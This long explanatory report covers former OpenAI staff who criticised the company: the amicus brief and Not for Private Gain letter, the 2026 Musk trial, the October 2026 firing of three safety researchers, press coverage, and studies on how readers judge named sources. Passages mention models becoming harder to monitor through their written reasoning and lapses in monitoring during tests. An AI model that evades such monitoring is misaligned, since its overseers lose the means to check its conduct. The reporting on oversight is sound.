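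The judge had been more welcoming to Encode, an AI safety campaign group with no inside knowledge of OpenAI. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent to its brief, but she accepted it anyway. Encode supported Musk's request to block the restructuring immediately. A judge has to weigh the public interest when deciding such a request, and Encode wrote about the risks to the public. The former employees filed their brief after she had ruled on that request. This is a likely explanation for the different treatment, but she did not compare the two briefs, and judges have broad discretion over whom to hear.

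Journalists therefore wanted firsthand accounts from the former employees, while the judge did not want them in a brief. Accounts of the staff meeting and Markov's accusation were news because they came from people who had been there. In court, such people normally testify as witnesses, and the other side can question them. A brief full of recollections would have put their evidence before the judge without that questioning.

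The judge's refusal of the brief did not mean that she disbelieved the former employees. She let several of Musk's most important claims continue, including fraud and breach of charitable trust, so the side the brief supported won a good deal without it.

#### How the press reported the refusal

Hardly anyone seems to have reported that the judge rejected the former employees' brief. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Dodge Musk's Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025) and Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* both led with the fraud claim, which was the bigger news. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) quoted the order at length and disclosed that its author, Eugene Volokh, had been local counsel on the brief, but did not mention that the judge had just rejected it. A search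 found discussion of the rejection on internet forums, but no news report.

The April articles reached a wide audience, and anyone who read in Reuters that the group had "filed a legal brief" would have had no reason to think the court never considered it.

### "Not For Private Gain" and the outcome of the restructuring

On 23 April 2025, while the former employees were still waiting for the judge's decision, a larger group published the Not for Private Gain letter, addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who regulate OpenAI's nonprofit. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry signed both the brief and the letter. Other signatories of the letter included Lessig, Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former OpenAI employees. There were ten, including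 the first signatory listed, Page Hedley, who worked there in 2017 and 2018.

The letter makes much the same case as the brief without taking Musk's side. It says that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to serve that purpose. It also says that the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. If control passed to a public benefit corporation, the letter argues, shareholders could sue over neglected profits, but nobody could sue on behalf of the public.

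OpenAI had said that the change would create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history. The signatories replied that no price could make up for the loss of control. They compared the change to a nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes. The comparison is dramatic, but it makes clear that money for health care and education, however much there is, does not buy influence over how a company builds AGI.

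OpenAI also argued that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff. This argument has some force, because OpenAI's charter says it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence. Not for Private Gain accepts that competitiveness may matter but says OpenAI had not explained why the nonprofit had to give up control for OpenAI to be competitive.

The signatories relied on OpenAI's articles of incorporation, its charter and its leaders' public remarks, such as Altman's 2017 statement that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". They hardly used their inside experience, and a reader could check nearly all of their evidence by following the footnotes. They also suggested 13 questions for the attorneys general to investigate, including what had changed since Altman told Congress in 2023 that the existing structure kept OpenAI focused on its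 mission. The attorneys general could demand answers from the company, whereas Gonzalez Rogers would not have done so on behalf of outsiders to a lawsuit.

Goldman covered both documents for Fortune, less than two weeks apart. Her headline about the letter quoted its warning of a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit mission, and the article mentioned Musk only as background. With no accusation against Altman's character to report, she spent most of the article on the letter's argument. Three Nobel laureates also backed the letter, so the absence of Musk and Markov may not fully explain that focus.

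OpenAI's spokesperson again mentioned Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", but this time the claim was wrong. The group told Fortune that none of the former OpenAI employees who had signed the letter worked at Anthropic, and Goldman added the correction to the article. A similar remark about anonymous critics would have been much harder to correct.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had talked to both attorneys general. The former employees could claim little of the credit, because the attorneys general had begun looking into the plan before the letter, a coalition of Californian charities and unions had been lobbying against it, and Musk's lawsuit was still pending. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead with conditions. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI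 Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

On paper, the twelve got the main thing they had asked for. But at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury in his closing argument that the foundation's control was only nominal. He said it had hired its first employees a month before the trial and spent most of its effort on grants. A week earlier, while questioning one of Musk's expert witnesses, a lawyer for Microsoft had pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission OpenAI could not afford. That question did not address the former employees' concern, which was who would be able to stop the company.

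### Former insiders at the trial

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury should hear the case, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order undoing the 2025 conversion.

On 7 May, Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, evidently the Rosemary Campbell named in the brief. She seems to have been the only one of the twelve former employees to testify. The local news site Piedmont Exedra gave a careful account of her testimony and reported that the line for seats that morning was the shortest of the trial so far.

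Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She said that while she was there, OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards products, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. She left in 2024, when OpenAI closed her team and she saw no other job there that would let her do the same work. Piedmont Exedra's article says the superalignment team also ended around then, in late 2024. But Saunders had told the Senate that September that the team no longer existed, so either Campbell or the reporter had conflated the two closures.

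The lawyer who cross-examined her asked whether she understood that AI development needed enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that OpenAI needed it for commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Nobody at the Senate hearing had pressed a former employee on this point. The question raised a real difficulty, because OpenAI had said as early as 2019 that it would need billions of dollars for computing to pursue its mission. But Campbell's answer is consistent with the charter, which says OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. The exchange left a disagreement about what the mission required, and did not undermine what she had said about the closure of her team.

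#### The former directors

The jury also heard recorded testimony from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. When Senator Hawley asked Toner in 2024 about inaccurate information from Altman, she said only what her confidentiality obligations allowed. A private confidentiality agreement does not usually excuse a witness from answering questions in a lawsuit, and both women were more forthcoming in their testimony.

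McCauley said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and described "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which summarises a Business Insider report, includes her most specific allegation, that Altman misled colleagues about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review before its launch. Company messages and the review body's records could confirm or refute that allegation, but they could not do the same for "toxic culture", the phrase that several outlets quoted.

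David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, then told the jury that no board should tolerate such conduct. Musk's lawyers were paying him, and he assumed they would prove the conduct had happened, so his testimony did not corroborate McCauley's.

According to Slashdot, Toner said that the board's main worry had been Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, and that ChatGPT's safety had come second. Her account gave little support to those who saw his dismissal as a fight over dangerous technology. She also said the directors feared he was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get his way. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who by then ran a rival AI company, gave similar evidence. Futurism reported that she confirmed Altman had "undermined" her and "pitted" executives against one another. Ilya Sutskever also testified.

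#### From AI safety to Altman's honesty

Musk's lawyers used much of this testimony to attack Altman. Tech Brew reported that during cross-examination Molo asked him, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and reminded him of the insiders who had called him untruthful. When Molo asked whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a culture of lying, Altman replied that he had not heard her testimony. He admitted to an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by the start-up fund Y Combinator, although he had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Altman's lawyers later complained to the judge in writing about Molo's accusations.

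Like Molo, most of the press focused on Altman's credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) presented the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Murati as evidence against it. The article also reported Altman's reply that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself and, after his death, for his children. Futurism followed its account of the cross-examination with the word "Brutal!" Piedmont Exedra instead reported in its headline that witnesses thought OpenAI had strayed from its ideals on safety and nonprofit control. Campbell said the most about safety work but nothing dramatic about Altman, and the more sensational reports gave her little attention.

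Like the 2025 brief, the insiders' accounts had little direct bearing on Musk's legal claims. McCauley joined the board in November 2018, the year Musk left, and Toner joined in 2021. They could describe how Altman treated his directors in 2023, but they had not been there when Musk made his early donations. Jurors who fully believed them might have had less trust in what Altman said about 2015, but would still have needed other evidence of a promise to Musk.

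Molo tried to close this gap in his closing argument by telling the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, OpenAI could not win. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the documents and "every other important witness" supported Altman, and that nobody supported Musk. She may have been right about Musk's donations, which were her subject, but her claim was wrong about the trial as a whole, since three former colleagues had questioned Altman's honesty or his conduct as a manager.

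### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, its executives and Microsoft.

OpenAI had raised this defence a year earlier, arguing that Altman had told Musk about the first for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The judge said then that she could not settle the point without more evidence. The jurors had to decide when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was suing over. Campbell, Toner and McCauley had no special knowledge of that. The jurors could have reached the same verdict whether or not they believed the three, so the verdict is not evidence for or against what they said.

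News reports differed in how clearly they explained that Musk lost because of a missed deadline. Goldman (2026) wrote in the second paragraph of *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury "did not rule on the merits". AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gave the missed deadline in the second half of its headline. Cai and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, wrote in their first sentence that the jury had found OpenAI "not liable" for allegedly straying from its mission, and explained the deadline in the second. Someone who read only the first sentence could reasonably have concluded that the jury had decided OpenAI did not stray.

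None of the three mentioned Campbell. AP named Toner and McCauley in one sentence, as witnesses to Altman's dismissal, and Reuters referred to "several witnesses" who had doubted his candour. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for its finding.

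## Statements by employees whom OpenAI dismissed

Rosie Campbell, William Saunders and most of the other critics who spoke up before 2026 had left OpenAI voluntarily. A company that has dismissed a critic can respond to a safety complaint by accusing the critic of misconduct, and it usually holds the records that would prove or disprove the accusation. Readers may also suspect that a dismissed critic wants revenge.

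Dismissal also removes one of the better reasons to trust a critic. Daniel Kokotajlo chose to risk his equity, which was good evidence that he meant what he said. A fired employee may lose just as much, but not by choice, so the loss is little evidence of sincerity. However, a company that wanted to get rid of a troublesome employee would also have a motive to allege misconduct, so an accusation without details is weak evidence against the person.

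In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, an American radio station that summarised the report, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called this "absolutely false", and outsiders could not tell who was right.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

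The earliest well-known case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. The technology news site The Information broke the story under the headline *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The headline included the company's reason, worded as an allegation, and linked the dismissals to Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman five months before. Aschenbrenner later said his dismissal was about security, though the headline could suggest it was about leaks or office politics.

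Aschenbrenner told his side about two months later, and Zvi summarised it. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. He then wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and got no response. After a major security incident he sent the memo to the board, and the company reprimanded him for it. In Zvi's telling, OpenAI then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a leak. Aschenbrenner said that what he had shared contained nothing secret, and that people at OpenAI shared such things all the time. He also said the company told him explicitly that it would not have fired him without the memo.

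That last claim matters most and is the hardest to check, since only Aschenbrenner and whoever told him could confirm it. If it is true, the leak was at most part of the reason. The memo's existence should be easier to confirm because members of the board received it. A board is supposed to oversee the company, so warning it about security is hard to describe as a leak, though managers may well resent an employee who goes over their heads.

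Zvi thought Aschenbrenner's case could be described as going outside the chain of command or as being "fired for whistleblowing under false pretenses", but the second only if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete. He wrote that OpenAI had still not responded more than a week after Aschenbrenner went public. In July 2024 the company told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, but it did not dispute most of his sequence of events.

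### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the story did not name them. The Journal later identified them, citing anonymous sources, as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), a blog post that compares the early coverage. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all relied on the Journal's story, so their reports are not independent evidence. Bot Mutiny found no statement from the researchers in the coverage it reviewed.

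The three researchers wrote afterwards that they had not told the media about their dismissal and would much rather have avoided the attention. Unlike the people who chose to sign the 2024 letter by name, they were identified to the newspaper by unnamed sources and had to decide whether to respond.

They did so a week later, on 8 October, with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to share the letter widely with staff. Each also posted a short account on X.

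All three had worked on AI safety for years. Korbak had earlier worked at Anthropic, Balesni had been a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Korbak and Balesni both worked on "chain-of-thought monitorability", or how well people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's newest models, known as Astra, had become harder to supervise in this way, and Korbak had been trying to find out why.

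#### Three people, three reasons

OpenAI has not published a separate reason for each dismissal. The researchers' own accounts, in the letter and on X, differ a good deal.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in | He was METR's technical contact, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | METR's staff; OpenAI's rules for the investigation |
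| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated with executives and directors, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | Those executives and directors; the material he sent |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove the access, then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to the IT department; access logs; the executive |

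Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that he was given the reason for his dismissal verbally, not in writing. He therefore could not show a reporter even a document stating what OpenAI had accused him of.

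Wang's account is the easiest to check. A dated request to remove her access would support much of it, though it would not show that she opened the email by accident. She warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", although by her own account her case did not involve such a group. Her dismissal supports that warning only if OpenAI used the email as a pretext, and she gave no direct evidence that it did.

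Balesni made the strongest claim about motive, writing on X that OpenAI had fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He could report what his managers told him, but this is his interpretation of their reasons.

The letter is more guarded. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they did not "believe" they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak had "made every effort" to act within the policies "as they then stood". They added that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies at the time. Korbak or Balesni may therefore have broken a written rule while doing what colleagues and managers considered normal. In that case, OpenAI's claim that they violated its policies and the researchers' claim that the company had changed its standards without telling anyone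 could both be true. The researchers' complaint that everyone at OpenAI is now "left guessing where the line is" would still stand.

#### Rumours that the letter made public

In the letter, the three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about security concerns over a secret technique behind Astra. They said they did not know who had leaked it. OpenAI had not publicly accused them of the leak. They added that the article had damaged their own work to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. This is a sensible argument about motive, but OpenAI could reply that people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt their own cause.

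They mentioned a second rumour, about a board-level memo that someone had supposedly shared. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they could not correct what they thought was a mistaken assumption.

Many readers must have learned of both suspicions from the denials. The three former employees could not ignore office gossip as easily as an anonymous source could, because newspapers had already named them and they wanted to work in the same small field again.

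The dismissed employees ended by asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company, to avoid developments that would make models even harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR.

### OpenAI's answer

In its first statement, OpenAI told the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In the parts that other outlets quoted, the company mentioned access to information and its handling, but no outside organisation. The detail about an outside organisation apparently came from the Journal's reporting.

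On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, OpenAI wrote on X that it had "parted ways with Jasmine, Mikita, and Tomek" after a thorough investigation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company described a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave NPR an internal memo about them.

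OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three that included a number of violations. A pattern is much more serious than the single mistaken click that Wang described. But the company did not describe any of the violations or say who had committed them, so readers cannot tell whether each of the three broke the rules repeatedly or OpenAI had added together a few incidents involving different people. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, and used the words "nothing concrete" in a subheading about the competing explanations.

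OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for giving so little detail. Employers seldom discuss dismissals, because of privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, and OpenAI could hardly publish the secrets it was trying to protect. But it chose to accuse three named people of repeated misconduct without giving readers a way to check the accusation.

#### The Signal chats

According to a more specific account that came out later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

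Someone leaking secrets would want messages that delete themselves, but so would many people who work in a secretive industry and are careful about their phones. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained designs. Greenblatt could say what he received, though he would not be a neutral witness.

The researchers also broadened their denial. In the letter, they had defended sharing information as part of their jobs. By the end of October, Constantin reported, they were saying that they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with Korbak's role, because METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without confidential information. They presumably meant that they had shared nothing without permission, so the dispute still depends on what OpenAI's rules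 allowed.

Free Press Journal's summary of its article also mentioned the arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who had allegedly bugged an executive meeting room. The only link it gave between the engineer and the three researchers was that the arrest came first. A hurried reader could easily have thought they were all part of one spying scandal.

### "Researchers", "fired employees" or "whistleblowers"

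On the first day, most outlets had only OpenAI's account. The Journal and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) both called the three employees "researchers". CBS attributed the accusation to the company, but "parts ways" is OpenAI's own phrase, and it obscures that the company fired them.

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) appeared the same evening. The progressive news site put a critic's reaction in its headline, and its summary quoted a campaigner who said Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". None of the three dismissed employees had yet spoken publicly, so the critic quoted in the headline was guessing, as the phrase "looks like" suggests.

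After the researchers published their letter, news reports differed in whose account they put first. Dent's (2026) Engadget article, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, began with the researchers and their fear of a "chilling" effect on staff. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) began with the company. The Associated Press report that ABC News published also began with the company, but its headline followed the researchers' account in calling the affair a "dispute over AI risks", which OpenAI denied it was.

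NPR called them "fired employees" in its headline and included their side, that they questioned the company's commitment to safety. None of the three answered NPR's requests for an interview, possibly on legal advice. NPR could therefore quote their written statements but could not ask Balesni what he had sent to whom, or Wang what was in the email.

The headline of Forlini's news report in Fortune took the word "abrupt" from the researchers' letter, but the article quoted OpenAI's first statement before turning to theirs. Three days later, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, used the dismissals to argue against letting AI companies regulate themselves in a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. All three disclosed that they help AI whistleblowers speak out, so readers could expect them to favour the researchers.

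Koch and the other two made their best point when they wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The dismissals became public two days later. Their description of the firings fits Korbak's account, and perhaps Balesni's, but not Wang's. They also listed occasions when OpenAI had been slow to disclose incidents involving its agents. That record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for proof, but it does not show that the researchers followed the rules.

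| Outlet | Date (2026) | Main words for the three | Whose account came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 1 October | Researchers | OpenAI's |
| CBS News | 1 October | Researchers | OpenAI's |
| Common Dreams | 1 October | Whistleblowers, safety experts | Outside critics' |
| Dent, Engadget | 9 October | Fired safety researchers | The researchers' |
| CBS News | 9 October | AI safety researchers | OpenAI's |
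| ABC News (AP report) | 9 October | Safety researchers | OpenAI's |
| NPR | October | Fired employees | The researchers', in the headline |
| Forlini, Fortune | 9 October | Safety team members, former employees | OpenAI's, after a headline that quotes the researchers |
| Koch, Fortune commentary | 12 October | Safety researchers | OpenAI's, set against its earlier promises |
| Constantin, The Next Web | 31 October | Whistleblowers, researchers | House Democrats' |

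"Whistleblower" is the most flattering of these words, but it does not fit the defence that Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave. A whistleblower discloses something that the organisation wants to hide, whereas they said that they had done authorised work and leaked nothing. They did not use the word in their letter. Calling them whistleblowers assumes that OpenAI was right about what they did and wrong only to object to it. "Researchers" is safer because it is true on either account.

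### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to object to the company's decision to fire "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The lawmakers sided with the researchers and were cautious about calling them whistleblowers, but they treated the sharing as a fact, which the researchers would have disputed.

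Constantin used both "fired" and "whistleblowers" in reporting the letter for The Next Web. The three are "fired safety researchers" in the headline on the page, while the title for search engines and social media has "OpenAI whistleblowers". Constantin wrote that the Democrats wanted Altman to promise not to fire "OpenAI whistleblowers who share safety information", omitting the letter's word "apparent".

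The lawmakers sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. A full answer to the last question would show whether Wang was right that the company habitually removed such people. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

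Casar and his colleagues mentioned two other employees who better fit the word "whistleblower". Citing The New York Times, they wrote that the two had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning these warnings.

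The twenty House members were in the minority, so they could not force OpenAI to reply. Searches in early December 2026 found no published answer to their letter, and no policy document, IT record or message that would show whether the three researchers had broken OpenAI's rules.

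## Experiments and surveys on whether audiences believe named sources

Many readers will have picked a side in the dispute between OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026, and the critics' names may have influenced them. Researchers can measure that influence by writing several versions of a news story that differ only in how they identify the source, then randomly assigning each participant one version. If one group finds its version more credible, the attribution is probably the reason.

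Experiments on whether audiences believe named sources have covered subjects such as police raids, water quality and party politics, so their results apply only indirectly to employees of AI labs.

### Named and unnamed versions of the same story

Smith (2007), in *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain*, found that people gave similar credibility ratings to a whistle-blowing story whether its sources were named or unnamed, although editors contend that anonymous sources damage credibility. But Duffy (2014), in *Anonymous Sources*, a history of journalists' rules on the subject, reports that Smith found people considered stories about personal allegations less credible when the sources were unnamed.

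This difference makes sense because most people can see why an employee who reports on a powerful organisation would want to hide, but they may be more suspicious of someone who attacks another person's character anonymously. If the same is true of AI, the anonymous complainants to the SEC lost little credibility by withholding their names, because their complaint was about contract clauses, and Todor Markov would have lost more if he had anonymously called Sam Altman a person of low integrity.

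In an experiment with 620 people in the United States and China, Pjesivac and Rui (2014) found that both Americans and Chinese rated stories with only anonymous sources as less credible than stories with identified sources. With that many participants, even a fairly small difference can be statistically reliable, so the result does not mean that readers dismissed the anonymous stories. News reports about AI labs also seldom rely entirely on anonymous sources. The Washington Post's article on the SEC complaint, for example, quoted an unnamed whistleblower but also quoted the whistleblowers' lawyer and Senator Grassley by name.

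Older experiments also disagree. Matthews reviews several in *Source Attribution and Perceptual Effects*. Culbertson and Somerick found in 1977 that identifying the source made no difference to how accurate or truthful people thought an article was. Hale found in 1984 that people were equally likely to believe three versions of a story that identified the source in varying detail. But Fedler and Counts found in 1981 that attribution had an effect that depended on the type of story. Duffy also cites a 2009 article by Sternadori and Thorson, *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories*.

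Duncan, Culver and colleagues may have found one reason for the disagreement. They wrote a political story that cited a researcher, and varied whether it named the researcher, whether it quoted or paraphrased them, and what political connection they had to the story. Each change had little or no effect by itself, but together they produced a discernible change in credibility. The combination is closer to ordinary reporting, because a journalist who names a critic usually also quotes them directly and mentions where they work. These details don't always help a named critic, since some connections make a source look worse.

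An experiment that changes only the name also misses much of what happens when an AI researcher goes on the record, because it keeps the rest of the story the same. In reality the rest can change a great deal, as it did after newspapers named the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed. So a name could have little effect in an experiment but a large effect, good or bad, on how the public sees a real critic.

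Surveys instead measure whether people approve of anonymous sources in principle. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories* (2020) found that 15 per cent of Americans said it was always acceptable for journalists to use them, 18 per cent said it never was, and about two-thirds took neither position. Someone who disapproves of anonymous sources may still believe a particular article that relies on one, which could be why Smith's respondents were more tolerant than editors expected. The Pew survey also dates from early 2020 and was about news in general, so it does not show whether people trust AI companies' staff more than their executives.

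### Job titles, documents and social media

Reporters who cannot name a source usually describe one, for example as "a former OpenAI employee". In an experiment with 147 students, Matthews tested whether such descriptions matter. The students read a story about a police raid in London that attributed the key information to unnamed police, government or security sources, or gave no source ("it is believed").

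The description of the source made almost no difference to how believable readers found the story. Average ratings ranged only from 2.86 to 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the choice of source explained less than 1 per cent of the variation between readers. But each group had fewer than 40 students, so Matthews could easily have missed a real difference of up to about half a point. All four versions also quoted a senior police officer and local residents, which may have made the story seem believable regardless of who supplied the key facts.

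The students' existing attitudes mattered much more. Their general trust in broadcast and online news explained about 17 per cent of the variation in believability, and their concern about security issues about 11 per cent. These correlations do not show that worry makes people believe a story, but they fit Casey Newton's expectation that the June 2024 letter would be a Rorschach test.

Citing documents may make a story more credible than describing a source does. *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources* (Sparks and Wagner, 2025) reports two experiments on the kinds of source that reporters commonly cite. According to the Brechner Center's *Study* (2025), 1,210 US residents took part online and read routine stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality. They found information more credible and more informative when the story attributed it to public records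 obtained through freedom of information requests than when it cited academic experts, social media or no source at all. The centre promotes freedom of information and Sparks once worked there, so the result suits both of them. A replication would be useful for that reason, though the sample was large and the finding is not surprising.

This suggests that the contracts Vox published in May 2024 persuaded more readers than another named former employee would have. The comparison is imperfect because a leaked contract lacks the government authority of an official record. Readers also have to trust that the leaked document is genuine, although OpenAI's apology settled this fairly quickly.

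Sparks and Wagner also found that people considered government and elite sources more credible in general, so Senator Grassley's statement about the SEC complaint probably made the story more believable.

Readers in the same study found a story that cited social media no more credible than one that cited no source. That is less encouraging for the critics of 2026, since Jacob Coxon and the three dismissed researchers all posted their accounts on X. A post by a named person with a known job is better evidence than "social media" in general, and readers may recognise this. Still, a critic who can choose would probably do better to give a reporter an interview or a document than to have the reporter quote a post.

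The experiment also deliberately used uncontroversial stories. Sparks plans to test political stories next. Those results should be more relevant to cases such as the former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI, where many readers would already have had an opinion of Musk.

#### How large the effect might be

*Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998), a meta-analysis, gives some idea of how much identifying sources affects persuasion. It combines the results of many experiments in which people read or heard a persuasive message that either did or did not identify the sources of its information.

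In the experiments that varied only whether a message cited sources, citing them raised both credibility and persuasion, with average correlations of 0.17 and 0.07. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the message with sources would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding it more credible than a randomly chosen person who saw it without them, and about a 54 per cent chance of being more persuaded. Both chances would be 50 per cent if sources made no difference.

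The figure for credibility comes from only four sets of messages and 553 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice that figure. The figure for persuasion comes from 13 sets and 2,106 people. Most of the messages cited sources that people were likely to respect, and two experiments with weaker sources gave opposite results.

These experiments are about advocates who cite other people, so they are more relevant to the footnotes of the Not for Private Gain letter than to whistleblowers who speak under their own names. They also suggest that it is easier to make people find a message credible than to change their minds. For example, someone could trust William Saunders more after seeing him testify under oath and still think AGI is decades away.

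### Speaking against one's own interest

Readers learn more from a name when it comes with a biography, because they can then ask why the person would make the statement. Psychologists call this attribution. If listeners can see a reason for a statement apart from its truth, such as money or loyalty, they tend to discount it. If the speaker had obvious reasons not to make the statement, they are more likely to conclude that the speaker made it because it is true.

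The standard example is an experiment that Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published in 1966. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes how a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Criminals are not usually credible, but this one had nothing to gain from the argument.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken separated two kinds of suspicion in 1978. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes the design. People read about a town whose main industry was polluting a river, and then read a speech in favour of the environment by a lawyer who was running for mayor. The experimenters varied two things about the lawyer:

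- **Background.** Some readers learned that the lawyer had previously been associated with environmental interests, and others that the association was with industry. An environmentalist might honestly see the facts in a slanted way. The researchers called this a knowledge bias.
- **Audience.** The lawyer spoke either to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism. A candidate might tell environmentalists what they wanted to hear. The researchers called this a reporting bias.

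In both cases, the speech was less persuasive when it said what readers expected. But readers thought the lawyer with the environmental background was sincere though mistaken, and that the lawyer who pleased the audience was insincere.

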